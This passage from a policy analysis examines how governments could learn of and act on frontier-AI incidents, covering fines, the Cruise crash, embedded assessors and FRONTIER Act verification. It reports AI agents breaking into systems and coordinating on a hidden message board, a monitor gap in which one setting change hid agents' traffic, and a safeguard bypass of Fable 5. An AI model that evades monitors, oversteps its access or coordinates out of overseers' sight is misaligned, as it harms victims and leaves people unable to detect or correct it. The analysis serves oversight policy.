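In this example, a company would have to hide an incident for most of a year, or nearly two years under the FRONTIER Act, before the maximum fine exceeded the cost of reporting. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after documenting it. A developer that took as long to report to the Secretary of Commerce would miss the AI Incident Reporting Act's seven-day deadline by 22 days and face a maximum fine of $44 million. California's current maximum is $1 million per violation, so at a 30 percent chance of discovery the expected fine is at most $300,000 per violation.

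These are also maximums, and the Secretary could set a much lower amount. A 2025 U.S. Senate bill would instead set a minimum fine of $1 million a day for developers that withhold information from a proposed federal evaluation programme, so a company could not count on a token fine.

The Kill Switch and FRONTIER Acts both set penalties ten times as high for disobeying an order as for failing to report. The incentive to comply is therefore strongest after the government has learned of the danger, which may never happen if the company stays silent. Raising the penalty for failing to report to the same level would cut the 334 days to 34.

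Congress could also make discovery more likely. If the chance of discovery were 60 percent, the necessary loss would fall from $667 million to $333 million, while at 5 percent it would rise to $4 billion. Discovery is probably least likely when an incident happens during internal use and has no outside victim. It was much more likely for the Hugging Face breach, since the victim had already found the name of an OpenAI server. The formula fits OpenAI's slower disclosure of the Medicare breach, though two cases prove little and OpenAI gave a different reason for the delay.

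### The Cruise crash

A company can also file a report and leave out the most important part. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, did this in 2023.

On the evening of October 2, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Its software then mistook the collision for a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over, and the taxi dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

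Cruise met with city, state and federal officials the next day. By then more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, according to a review Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The review found that staff played or tried to play the full video at several meetings, but that internet trouble interfered and nobody mentioned the dragging. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with showing that the other driver had caused the crash. The company also left the dragging out of its written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator.

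California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) maintained that the video it saw ended when the taxi first stopped. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and obtained the full video on October 13, eleven days after the crash. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits eleven days later, on October 24, and Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide on October 26. The full video showed a flaw in software that ran the whole fleet, and in November Cruise recalled 950 cars to fix it.

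Cruise's fines were small:

| Authority | Fine |
|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice, after Cruise admitted filing a false report | $500,000 |

The other consequences were much worse. Cruise's chief executive resigned in November 2023, and in December the company dismissed nine executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business a year later, citing the cost of expansion and growing competition, so the incomplete report was not the only cause. The DMV had also found the cars unsafe, and might have suspended the permits even if Cruise had told it everything on the first day.

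Grossman's buyers would have assumed that Cruise was leaving out something terrible. The officials didn't suspect this because the account they heard was plausible and seemed complete. The omission came to light because Cruise had dealt with several agencies that could compare what they knew, a risk that a developer reporting to a single office does not face.

Cruise also needed a state permit to operate, so California could impose a much larger loss than any of the fines by withdrawing it. American frontier developers need no such permit. The FRONTIER Act text in the U.S. House of Representatives comes closest to requiring one, because it would bar large developers from building or running frontier models without a current registration. But the penalty for violating that ban would be only $10,000 a day.

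### Lighter sanctions for companies that report

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, two Harvard law professors, worked out how a government could reward companies for coming forward without encouraging them to break the law. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, start with an authority that catches a violator with probability *p* and fines it *s*. The authority then offers a smaller fine, *r*, to anyone who confesses. Violators confess if

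*r* ≤ *p* × *s*.

If the full fine is $100 million and the chance of being caught is 30 percent, a violator expects to lose $30 million. Reducing the fine to $30 million for violators that confess gives companies no more reason to break the law, and with a slightly smaller fine a violator would rather confess. Confessions also reduce the number of investigations needed. Suppose 20 companies out of 100 have broken a rule and the authority normally investigates 30 percent of all companies. If the 20 confess, it investigates 30 percent of the other 80, which means 24 investigations instead of 30. The result also holds when an action causes harm only sometimes and companies have to report the harm, as with a developer whose agents occasionally break into something.

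The model leaves out the other costs of reporting. A developer that confesses in the earlier example loses $200 million from the halt and lawsuits, whatever the fine. Silence brings a 30 percent chance of the same loss plus the full fine. The developer will therefore confess only if

*r* ≤ 0.3*s* − $140 million.

If the full fine is $600 million, a developer will confess if offered a reduced fine of up to $40 million, compared with $180 million in the original model. If the full fine is below $467 million, the developer will stay silent even if the government offers to waive it, because the halt costs so much more than the fine.

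The AI Kill Switch Act, also before the U.S. House of Representatives, takes a small step toward this approach. When setting a fine, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider whether the company had voluntarily disclosed its violation. But the bill doesn't specify a discount, so the company would have to disclose the violation before knowing how much that would reduce its fine. A published discount, such as 80 percent for a report made before the government asks, would be easier to rely on.

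A discount can also be too generous. If the penalty after confessing is lower than the expected penalty for staying silent, the discount weakens the deterrent against carelessness. An early report may be worth some loss of deterrence if it lets the government limit the harm. Congress could keep the full penalty for the careless conduct and reduce only the penalty for late reporting, but that would do little to encourage reporting by a company mainly worried about being punished for the conduct.

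### Limits on how officials may use a report

The AI Incident Reporting Act would reduce the legal risk of reporting instead. Nobody could use a developer's report against it in a lawsuit, a prosecution or an administrative proceeding. The same would apply to any material that the developer created solely to prepare the report. Federal, state and local governments also could not use the information to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it. There are three exceptions:

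- Officials may use the information to respond to a risk or prevent it.
- They may use it to enforce the reporting duty itself.
- Anyone may hold the developer liable on the basis of information obtained independently of the report.

These exceptions keep the bill from giving complete immunity. A victim could still demand the developer's logs, because the company did not create them solely for the report. The Secretary could presumably also rely on a report when restricting a dangerous model under another law, since that would count as preventing a risk.

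The protection could still shield some wrongdoing. Suppose a report reveals that a company switched off its monitoring to save money, and a state attorney general then subpoenas the records that prove it. The company could argue that the records are not independent evidence, because the state learned what to ask for from the report. The bill doesn't settle the question. A company that expected trouble might put every embarrassing fact into a report to make those facts harder to use later. Congress could prevent this by stating that the protection covers the report but not the underlying records, however investigators learned of them. That would weaken the incentive to report, but lawyers for a company with a serious incident would probably expect investigators to reach those records anyway.

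Aviation offers the main evidence that such protection works. Pilots and other aviation workers can report safety problems to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes names, and with some exceptions the regulator can't use the reports for enforcement. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, the system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the US railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part.

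The paper attributes much of the aviation system's success to early industry involvement and trust in NASA, which does not regulate airlines, but describes similar cooperation among competing AI developers as doubtful. In 2024, Croxton and colleagues proposed a similar voluntary reporting hub for AI, probably at NIST, at a cost of $10 million to $25 million a year. Such a hub could help developers report near misses and share lessons. In an emergency, however, the recipient must know which company is involved and be able to act against it, so an anonymous report to a neutral agency would be of little use.

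Confidentiality rules address developers' fear of leaks. The AI Incident Reporting Act would exempt reports from public records laws and preserve trade secret protection and attorney-client privilege. The same restrictions would apply to any agency with which the Secretary shared a report. The FRONTIER Act would limit access to officials with a specific need to know, though state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports.

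Secrecy also removes some of the pressure on officials. If only a few of them know about a warning, nobody outside can ask why they ignored it. Secrecy can leave customers using a system that the government knows to be dangerous. Delaying publication would keep a weakness secret until somebody fixed it, but a permanent exemption can hide the government's mistakes as well as the company's secrets.

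### The incentive not to look

A developer can avoid reporting an incident by never discovering it. Suppose that searching old logs costs $5 million and has a 10 percent chance of turning up an incident that would cost $200 million to report. If the developer could keep any discovery secret without penalty, the search would cost only $5 million. If a large penalty guaranteed that it would report, the search would cost an average of $25 million. Larger penalties for concealment thus give developers more reason not to search, because the reporting deadlines in the bills start only when a company knows of an incident or has reason to believe one occurred.

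OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it chose to search billions of old runs. A company that had kept fewer logs, or declined to search them, might have had nothing to report. Arnold and Llerena, who saw that risk assessments can also give companies an incentive not to look for problems, suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports so that they don't suffer for what they find. There are so few frontier developers, though, that officials and rivals could often guess who had sent a report.

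A more direct remedy is to require developers to look for incidents. A law could specify which logs they must keep, which models they must monitor and how often they must search old records for incidents they missed. The AI Incident Reporting Act imposes no such duty. The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set minimum standards for large developers' safety frameworks. Those standards must address how a developer identifies incidents, so the Under Secretary could use them to require monitoring.

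A testing duty also makes silence more informative. If every developer has to run a given test by June 1, officials know on June 2 that a result exists, as in the last row of the score table. If a developer hasn't reported its result, officials would have grounds to call immediately.

The main objection to required tests is that they go out of date. A developer could pass every one while missing a new kind of behaviour, and might stop looking once it had passed. Random checks of stored logs by outsiders would make this harder, since the developer would not know which runs they'd choose. Leniency toward incidents that a developer finds in its own searches would also help.

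### Whistleblowers

Employees can report what their company hides. If ten people know about an incident and each has an independent 5 percent chance of telling the government, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent. With 100 people, it is more than 99 percent. But people who work together share managers and reasons to keep quiet, so their decisions are not independent. At Cruise, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, yet the DMV heard about it from another agency.

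In their September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" alongside the summer's AI incidents. They also accused companies of not being fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. The letter does not describe the accounts, so readers cannot tell from it whether they revealed anything the companies had not disclosed. It says whistleblower protections deserve attention but does not include them in its minimum demands.

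California's SB 53 already requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. It also forbids developers from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic danger, but only if those employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who found an agent's hidden notes while fixing a server might not qualify. The AI Incident Reporting Act and the AI Kill Switch Act contain no protection against retaliation, and the summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions none. Employees could use the FRONTIER Act's confidential channel for the public, but they would risk retaliation if their employer identified them.

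Croxton and colleagues recommended barring employers from blocking or punishing employees who report credible threats to the hub they proposed. They cited 2024 reports that OpenAI had used nondisparagement agreements to discourage employees from speaking out. Companies may object that an employee who sees only part of an incident could raise a false alarm or reveal secrets. A secure government channel limits the risk to secrets because the employee need not go to a journalist, and officials can call the company to check whether an alarm is false.

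A whistleblower also has to recognise that something is wrong. The OpenAI employees who saw agents using a message board in May and June 2026 did not think this was serious enough to stop the work, so they would have had little reason to report it to the government.

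## Can people placed inside the developer close the gap?

A government would depend less on whistleblowers if an outside monitor worked inside the company. A monitor who works beside the engineers can see an alarm when they do and isn't responsible for finishing the product. Whether a warning reaches the government depends on who employs the monitor, what the company has to show them and whom they may contact.

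| Role | Employer | Access | Whom they can warn | Power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government liaison | A public authority | Whatever the company agrees to show | Their own agency, at once | None |
| Public inspector | A regulator | Whatever the law entitles them to see | Their own agency, at once | Usually none personally, but the regulator can issue orders |
| Embedded assessor | An independent organization | Whatever the contract allows | Whoever the contract allows | None |

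People in these roles can shorten the time taken by detection and notice, but someone else still has to decide on a halt and carry it out. In the invented case of the password-copying agent, detection took four days and notice another ten. The table shows what an outsider on the premises might have changed.

| Who is inside the company | Time until the agent stops |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 16 days 6 hours |
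| An assessor who may warn only the company | 16 days 6 hours |
| A liaison who hears from the engineer and tells the government within an hour | 6 days 7 hours |
| The same liaison, plus an assessor whose earlier tests cut detection to one day | 3 days 7 hours |

The second row shows what happens if the company ignores the assessor. A company that listened could stop the agent much sooner, but the government would still know nothing until the company chose to tell it.

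### Inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission once relied on inspectors who travelled to plants from regional offices. It began stationing some of them at the plants in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors, according to Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

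A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.70, gives resident inspectors the same immediate access to the plant that regular employees have and requires the company to provide them with an office. Employees may not tell one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. Inspectors may stay at one plant for no more than seven years, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

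A resident inspector can't order the operators to shut down a reactor. The inspector raises the problem with the plant's managers and with the commission, whose senior officials can issue an order that takes effect immediately. Often no order is necessary, because the plant's licence lists conditions under which the operators must shut the reactor down themselves, and an inspector on site makes those conditions hard to ignore. American frontier AI developers hold no such licence, so an assessor at one of these companies has no equivalent list of shutdown conditions to cite.

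Meat inspectors have more direct power. Charnock and colleagues note that American plants may not slaughter animals for human food unless a federal inspector is continuously present, so the work has to stop if the inspector leaves. A similar rule could apply to a risky training run, which can usually wait a day. It would work much less well for a model already on sale to the public, because an inspector's illness could cut off hospitals and power companies that rely on it.

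### Bank examiners and Silicon Valley Bank

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, keeps examiners permanently on site at those with assets above $500 billion. Federal law lets them look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. When they find a weakness, they tell the bank to fix it, and the agency can follow up with an enforceable order. They keep most findings confidential, partly because news of a weakness could start a run on the bank.

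Examiners can see a problem and still not act in time, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank. The Federal Reserve had assigned the bank a dedicated team of supervisors. The bank's assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021. In November 2021, the supervisors told the bank that it was managing its liquidity (its ability to pay depositors who wanted their money back) badly. In 2022, they lowered their rating of its management and began work on an enforcement agreement, but they had not finished it when the bank failed in March 2023.

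The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, published that April, found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had not fully appreciated how serious the weaknesses were, and they did too little to make the bank quickly fix the ones they identified. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to gather more evidence than in the past before reaching a conclusion.

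The supervisors had sixteen months between their liquidity findings and the failure, but the run took about two days. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9, and the bank expected them to request another $100 billion on March 10, the day regulators closed it. An AI emergency could similarly involve months of minor findings and then a few hours to act. OpenAI's agents had been using their message board for weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, which took three days.

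The case is weak evidence against placing people inside companies, since the review found that poor follow-up was more to blame than lack of access. But it suggests that an assessor's findings need deadlines. If a developer had to fix a serious monitoring failure within a week or suspend the work it affected, an overdue repair would be reason enough to act, without proof that a disaster was near.

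### METR at Anthropic

In March 2026, an employee of the evaluation group METR became the first outsider to assess a frontier developer's internal systems from the inside. The employee spent three weeks attacking some of the software that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. Charnock and colleagues describe two of the weaknesses that METR found. Changing a single setting made agents' traffic appear to come from a program the monitors did not cover. The other weakness was a bug that left some agents unmonitored when a main agent had started them, which Anthropic fixed within 24 hours.

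METR called the first flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. An outsider testing the finished model over the internet would not have found it, because the flaw was in the software around the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final model could not have caught the problems that led to the Hugging Face breach, because those problems arose much earlier in development.

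Repairing monitors may also be the best use of a small team, because assessors can't read enough logs to find rare misconduct by themselves. Suppose that one agent run in 10,000 is dangerous and six assessors each read 50 runs a day, chosen at random. Their chance of seeing a dangerous one on any given day is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)<sup>300</sup> ≈ 3 percent,

and they would need about 23 days to have an even chance. If they instead improved a monitor that checks every run, they could shorten detection for all of them.

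Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later committed the company to hosting outside reviewers continuously, with desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessors. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had such access. It compared them to resident bank examiners, though bank examiners work for the government. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Amodei's proposed terms allowed redactions to protect security, legal privilege, commercial secrets and other companies' confidential information, but not to remove findings just because they were unfavourable.

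METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, tested these terms. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that this raised concern about how close companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own.

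Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers speed up. It is reasonable to keep the evidence from the public for that reason, since faster progress could make the danger worse, but it is a poor reason to keep it from a government, which would need it to judge whether a halt was justified. It is unclear whether any government received an unredacted copy.

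### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI first let embedded assessors in after the Hugging Face breach. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, planned to spend two days at its offices but worked there for six, in July and August 2026. They asked for more transcripts when the first set proved limited, and OpenAI agreed to the extra visits. But they could not question the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement.

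In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations.

| Assessor | What it will study | A notable limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | It can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
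| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards; later, OpenAI's monitors | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating | It can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |

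Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will be embedded for four months. Transluce will have only six weeks, starting in early December, though it and OpenAI intend to arrange a fuller assessment in early 2027. Transluce's staff will be able to read models' raw written reasoning, including that of at least one internal model, but its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that this access is not comparable to an employee's.

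Several safety researchers thought OpenAI had fallen well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners for valuable work and deserved some credit because nobody had forced it to do this. But he also thought the agreements did not keep Altman's promise.

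The missing Slack access could matter a great deal in an emergency. Two groups of employees saw the agents' message board before the Hugging Face break-in. An assessor who could read both groups' messages might have connected their observations, but one confined to a single training run probably would not have.

The rules on conversations let Apollo talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that there is a process for getting official statements about things they have learned informally. That process may work well for a report due in four months, but an engineer who wanted to report a danger that managers were ignoring would have to accept that the managers would find out.

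### Whom an assessor may call

An assessor who discovers that an agent is attacking a hospital should already know whether their contract allows them to call the government, but the published terms of current arrangements give little guidance on this.

| Person inside | Route for a serious concern | May warn a government at once, without the company's consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear resident inspector | The inspector's own agency | Yes |
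| Resident bank examiner | The examiner's own agency | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | Anthropic; no formal route beyond it published | Unclear |
| METR at Anthropic since October | Unclear | Unclear |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Apollo, Goodfire and METR at OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Company contact, executives, then a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board | No such route named |

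Transluce has the clearest published escalation route. It can take disagreements about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee, and can approach the committee directly if necessary. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. This protects Transluce against an obstructive manager, but the committee is part of OpenAI, and the route seems meant for disputes about the assessment rather than emergencies.

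An assessor's contract may allow a warning even if it doesn't clearly say so. An assessor facing an imminent danger to life would probably call the police whatever the contract said, and other laws might protect that call. But these contracts normally include confidentiality duties, and an assessor who is unsure of them may lose hours consulting lawyers. California's whistleblower protection may not help, because it covers certain employees of a developer, and an assessor works for somebody else.

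Charnock and colleagues recommend that an assessor report first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and in exceptional cases to a government. The assessor and the developer would agree in advance on the threshold for involving the government, which agency to tell and what to redact. The paper also recommends protection from retaliation and exceptions to confidentiality, so that an individual assessor could still go to the authorities if these steps failed.

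The sequence suits a dispute over a weak monitor, which can wait for the board to consider it, but it is too slow when an agent is already attacking somebody. An agreement could let the assessor call the company and the government at the same time whenever a system is causing or about to cause serious harm, and keep the slower steps for everything else. The company would lose little, because the call would not itself halt the system and the company could give officials its own account within minutes.

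Charnock and colleagues argue that giving assessors any way to report to government may make developers less willing to admit them. This is a serious problem while access is voluntary, because the companies with the most to hide could refuse, and only those that admitted assessors would risk being reported. A law requiring every large developer to admit assessors would remove the advantage of refusing.

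### Verification organizations under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a federally licensed private body, to assess continuously whether they were controlling catastrophic risks well enough. The requirement would cover their internal use of models as well as public releases.

The July text in the U.S. House of Representatives would give an IVO much more access than OpenAI's assessors have. On request, the developer would have to provide timely access to unredacted records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary for the work. It could impose only narrow confidentiality and security rules. At least every six months, the IVO would report to the Under Secretary of Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the report before officials read it. The IVO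 would also have to describe any important limit on what it could see.

The private contracts leave this question open, but the emergency rule settles it. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan, an IVO that finds that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, so that the Secretary can consider an emergency order. The IVO does not need the developer's consent.

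But 72 hours is a long time for a danger that is imminent by definition. The same bill gives a developer only 24 hours to report its most urgent incidents. The IVO's 72 hours also start only when it reaches its conclusion, and the summary sets no deadline for reaching one. A good IVO would surely call sooner, but Congress could require an immediate call and leave the 72 hours for a written explanation.

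The threshold is also very high, because the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, like the states', requires mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. The Medicare breach fell far short of that, and the IVO could reasonably have decided that the Hugging Face breach did too. For lesser dangers, the bill relies on the six-monthly reports and the developer's own incident reports. An IVO that sees a developer ignore a reportable incident should also have a duty to tell the Under Secretary.

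The bill does not require an IVO to keep staff at the developer's offices. An organization that works mainly by requesting records has to know what to ask for, and nobody would have thought to request the contents of a message board that agents had built on an unremarkable server. Stationing an assessor at the developer permanently would help, particularly if the assessor could also see the company's alarms as they arrived.

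The rules for losing a licence might encourage IVOs to report every weakness they can think of. An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately controlled, unless it had reported the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. If IVOs reported everything, officials would miss fewer dangers but might struggle to tell which findings were urgent. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors faced a similar problem, with 31 findings open at once.

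The requirement would not cover every developer, because it applies only to a company that has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the preceding three years. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but points out that a research company could spend far more than $10 billion before it had any revenue. Such a company would run all of its models internally, where outsiders know least. King would apply the requirement to any company that passes either threshold.

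The system would also be slow to start. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules and would then have to license an IVO with room for a client. Developers would then have a year to retain one. If the Under Secretary used all 180 days, no company would have to retain an IVO until about a year and a half after the bill became law. The sponsors' November revision may change these details.

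### Government officials at AI companies

Governments already have specialists who could act as liaisons. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute has also tested companies' models before release. These arrangements were for research and model testing, which don't require an official at the company. A government would learn little from them about an internal agent that started misbehaving between tests.

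A liaison could fill that gap without becoming a regulator. The official would have a desk at the company, or at least a standing line to its on-call team, and would see the most severe alarms when the staff did. The official could then immediately tell the government which system was involved and whether it was still running. King notes that CAISI has no regulatory authority. This might help a liaison, because engineers may speak more freely to someone who can't fine them, as pilots do when they report safety problems to NASA. But a liaison who is there by invitation sees only what the company chooses to show and has to leave when the company asks.

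A liaison with a security clearance could also pass information from the government to the company. After learning of a foreign attack or a weakness in a rival's model, the liaison could tell the company where to look, though the agency might first have to clear some of the company's staff. Private assessors generally can't do this because they have no access to secret intelligence.

Requiring security clearances would narrow the choice of liaisons. The United States generally grants them only to citizens, after an investigation that can take months, and many AI researchers are foreign. One solution is to have a cleared official carry warnings and assessors without clearances do the technical work. Companies may also vet the people placed inside them. OpenAI must approve each of Transluce's embedded staff and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Under nuclear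 safeguards, countries must similarly consent to the individual international inspectors who visit them. A company could reject a critic on the pretext of security, so a refusal should come with a reason that a third party can check.

Officials inside a private company could also give the state improper influence over it. They might press the company to change its models' responses on political topics, or report on its customers. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic makes this fear plausible. A law could limit a liaison to defined safety information, forbid instructions to the company and require a record of every message. Private assessors offer more protection, because officials would see only what an assessor had a reason to report, but the government would still depend on somebody else's judgement of what was serious.

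### Capture, secrecy and scarce experts

People who work beside a company's staff for years may come to see its problems as the staff do. When inspectors become too sympathetic to a company, their regulator is said to be captured. Resident nuclear inspectors rotate partly to prevent this, and some senior bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock et al. suggest similar rules for AI assessors, and also suggest that colleagues based outside the developer review the assessors' findings.

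Assessors also have a more immediate reason to be polite, because most want to be invited back. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but it hopes for broader access next year, which only OpenAI can grant. Goodfire has valuable commercial ties to protect. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Under the FRONTIER Act, each developer would choose its own IVO. King expects competition to reward organizations that are fast, competent and rigorous, since the government could revoke the licence of a careless one. But the developer would be the customer, and it may value speed and a low price more than rigour. If the Under Secretary assigned IVOs instead, an IVO could not lose its client by writing a harsh report.

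Secrets are harder to protect when more people know them. An assessor may overhear conversations or see systems unrelated to the assessment, and outside organizations can be easier to attack than a large AI company. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026: attackers stole a key for using public models, and attackers later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes that they reached nothing sensitive. The risk of such attacks is partly an argument for embedding, since an assessor who works on a company laptop in a company office keeps less sensitive material elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues add that assessors bound by a waiting period may be less likely to carry secrets to a competitor than the developer's own engineers, who can often switch without waiting.

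Lawyers may worry more about what assessors write down. A US court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a breach, and people harmed by an AI system could similarly demand an assessor's notes. Staff who know this may say less, or have difficult conversations without the assessor. The AI Incident Reporting Act proposes limits on using incident reports in court, and these limits could also cover an assessor's emergency call.

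Few people can do this work, and demand for them is growing. Assessors need to understand how developers train, monitor and secure their models, and developers pay most for those same skills. Charnock and colleagues warn that embedding staff could take them away from testing models before release. King argues that licensed IVOs would create a market that attracts former AI company engineers, insurance specialists and staff from government institutes. METR had already raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But higher salaries will not quickly produce experienced assessors, and IVOs would recruit from the same small group as CAISI.

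Placing six people at each of five developers would take only 30 people, fewer than the resident inspectors at 20 nuclear plants. But emergencies can happen at any hour, and keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes just over four people working 40 hours each, or five or six allowing for holidays and illness. A team of six would therefore have to choose between monitoring alarms around the clock and studying the company's systems in depth.

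The developer already has engineers on call all night, so the assessors could rely on them to monitor alarms. Software could send every severe alarm to an assessor's phone and a government duty officer at the same time as the company's staff. On June 27, such an alarm would have reached someone outside OpenAI while the ExploitGym run was still going, two weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. That person might also have decided it wasn't serious, but OpenAI's on-call team would not have been the only people able to ask about it.

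## Can a government judge what it is told in time?

An official who receives an alarm still has to work out whether it is real. The US government has forced a developer to withdraw AI models only once, in June 2026. Officials decided in about a day, and the developer, Anthropic, took the models offline less than five hours after the order arrived. The two sides then took 18 days to settle what had to change before the models could return.

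### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released two versions of its most capable model. Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted organizations to defend their own systems. Fable 5 went on general sale with added safeguards that block dangerous requests. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped the company attack those safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch.

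Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government heard about it almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a June 11 call about something else. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, whom he told that other companies' models worried him too. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico account in which the government had instead asked Amazon for feedback on the model. By the morning of June 12, at least five other companies had also raised concerns with senior officials, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*.

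Accounts of June 12 differ. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A person familiar with Anthropic said the company got 90 minutes and had not heard about a national security threat before then. Both accounts could be true if the whole argument took place that day.

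The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that it required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. Anthropic had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Amodei called the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, about this effect, and Lutnick replied that it was the goal.

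The letter cited the department's powers to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and to require a licence when something might reach a hostile country's military intelligence service. Using them this way was new. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

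### What officials knew and what Anthropic disputed

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find flaws in software. It found several, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials and Anthropic drew very different conclusions from this:

| Question | Officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It unlocked dangerous hacking abilities | It allowed routine defensive work that the safeguards blocked only as a precaution |
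| Could other models do the same? | No other model on the market was as capable as Mythos | Several weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight that it tested could write the same exploit |
| Had anyone misused it? | They reportedly suspected that a Chinese-linked group had | Nobody had shown it a bypass that led to harm |

The two answers in the second row can both be right. Officials were comparing everything the models could do, while Anthropic was comparing what Amazon had got out of Fable. The important question was how much more the same technique could extract. A prompt that finds minor flaws in one program might find serious ones in a bank's software. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos. Trying the technique on harder targets would test that claim. A US official told Axios that the government ran its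 own tests, but without the results, outsiders can't tell whether those tests included harder targets.

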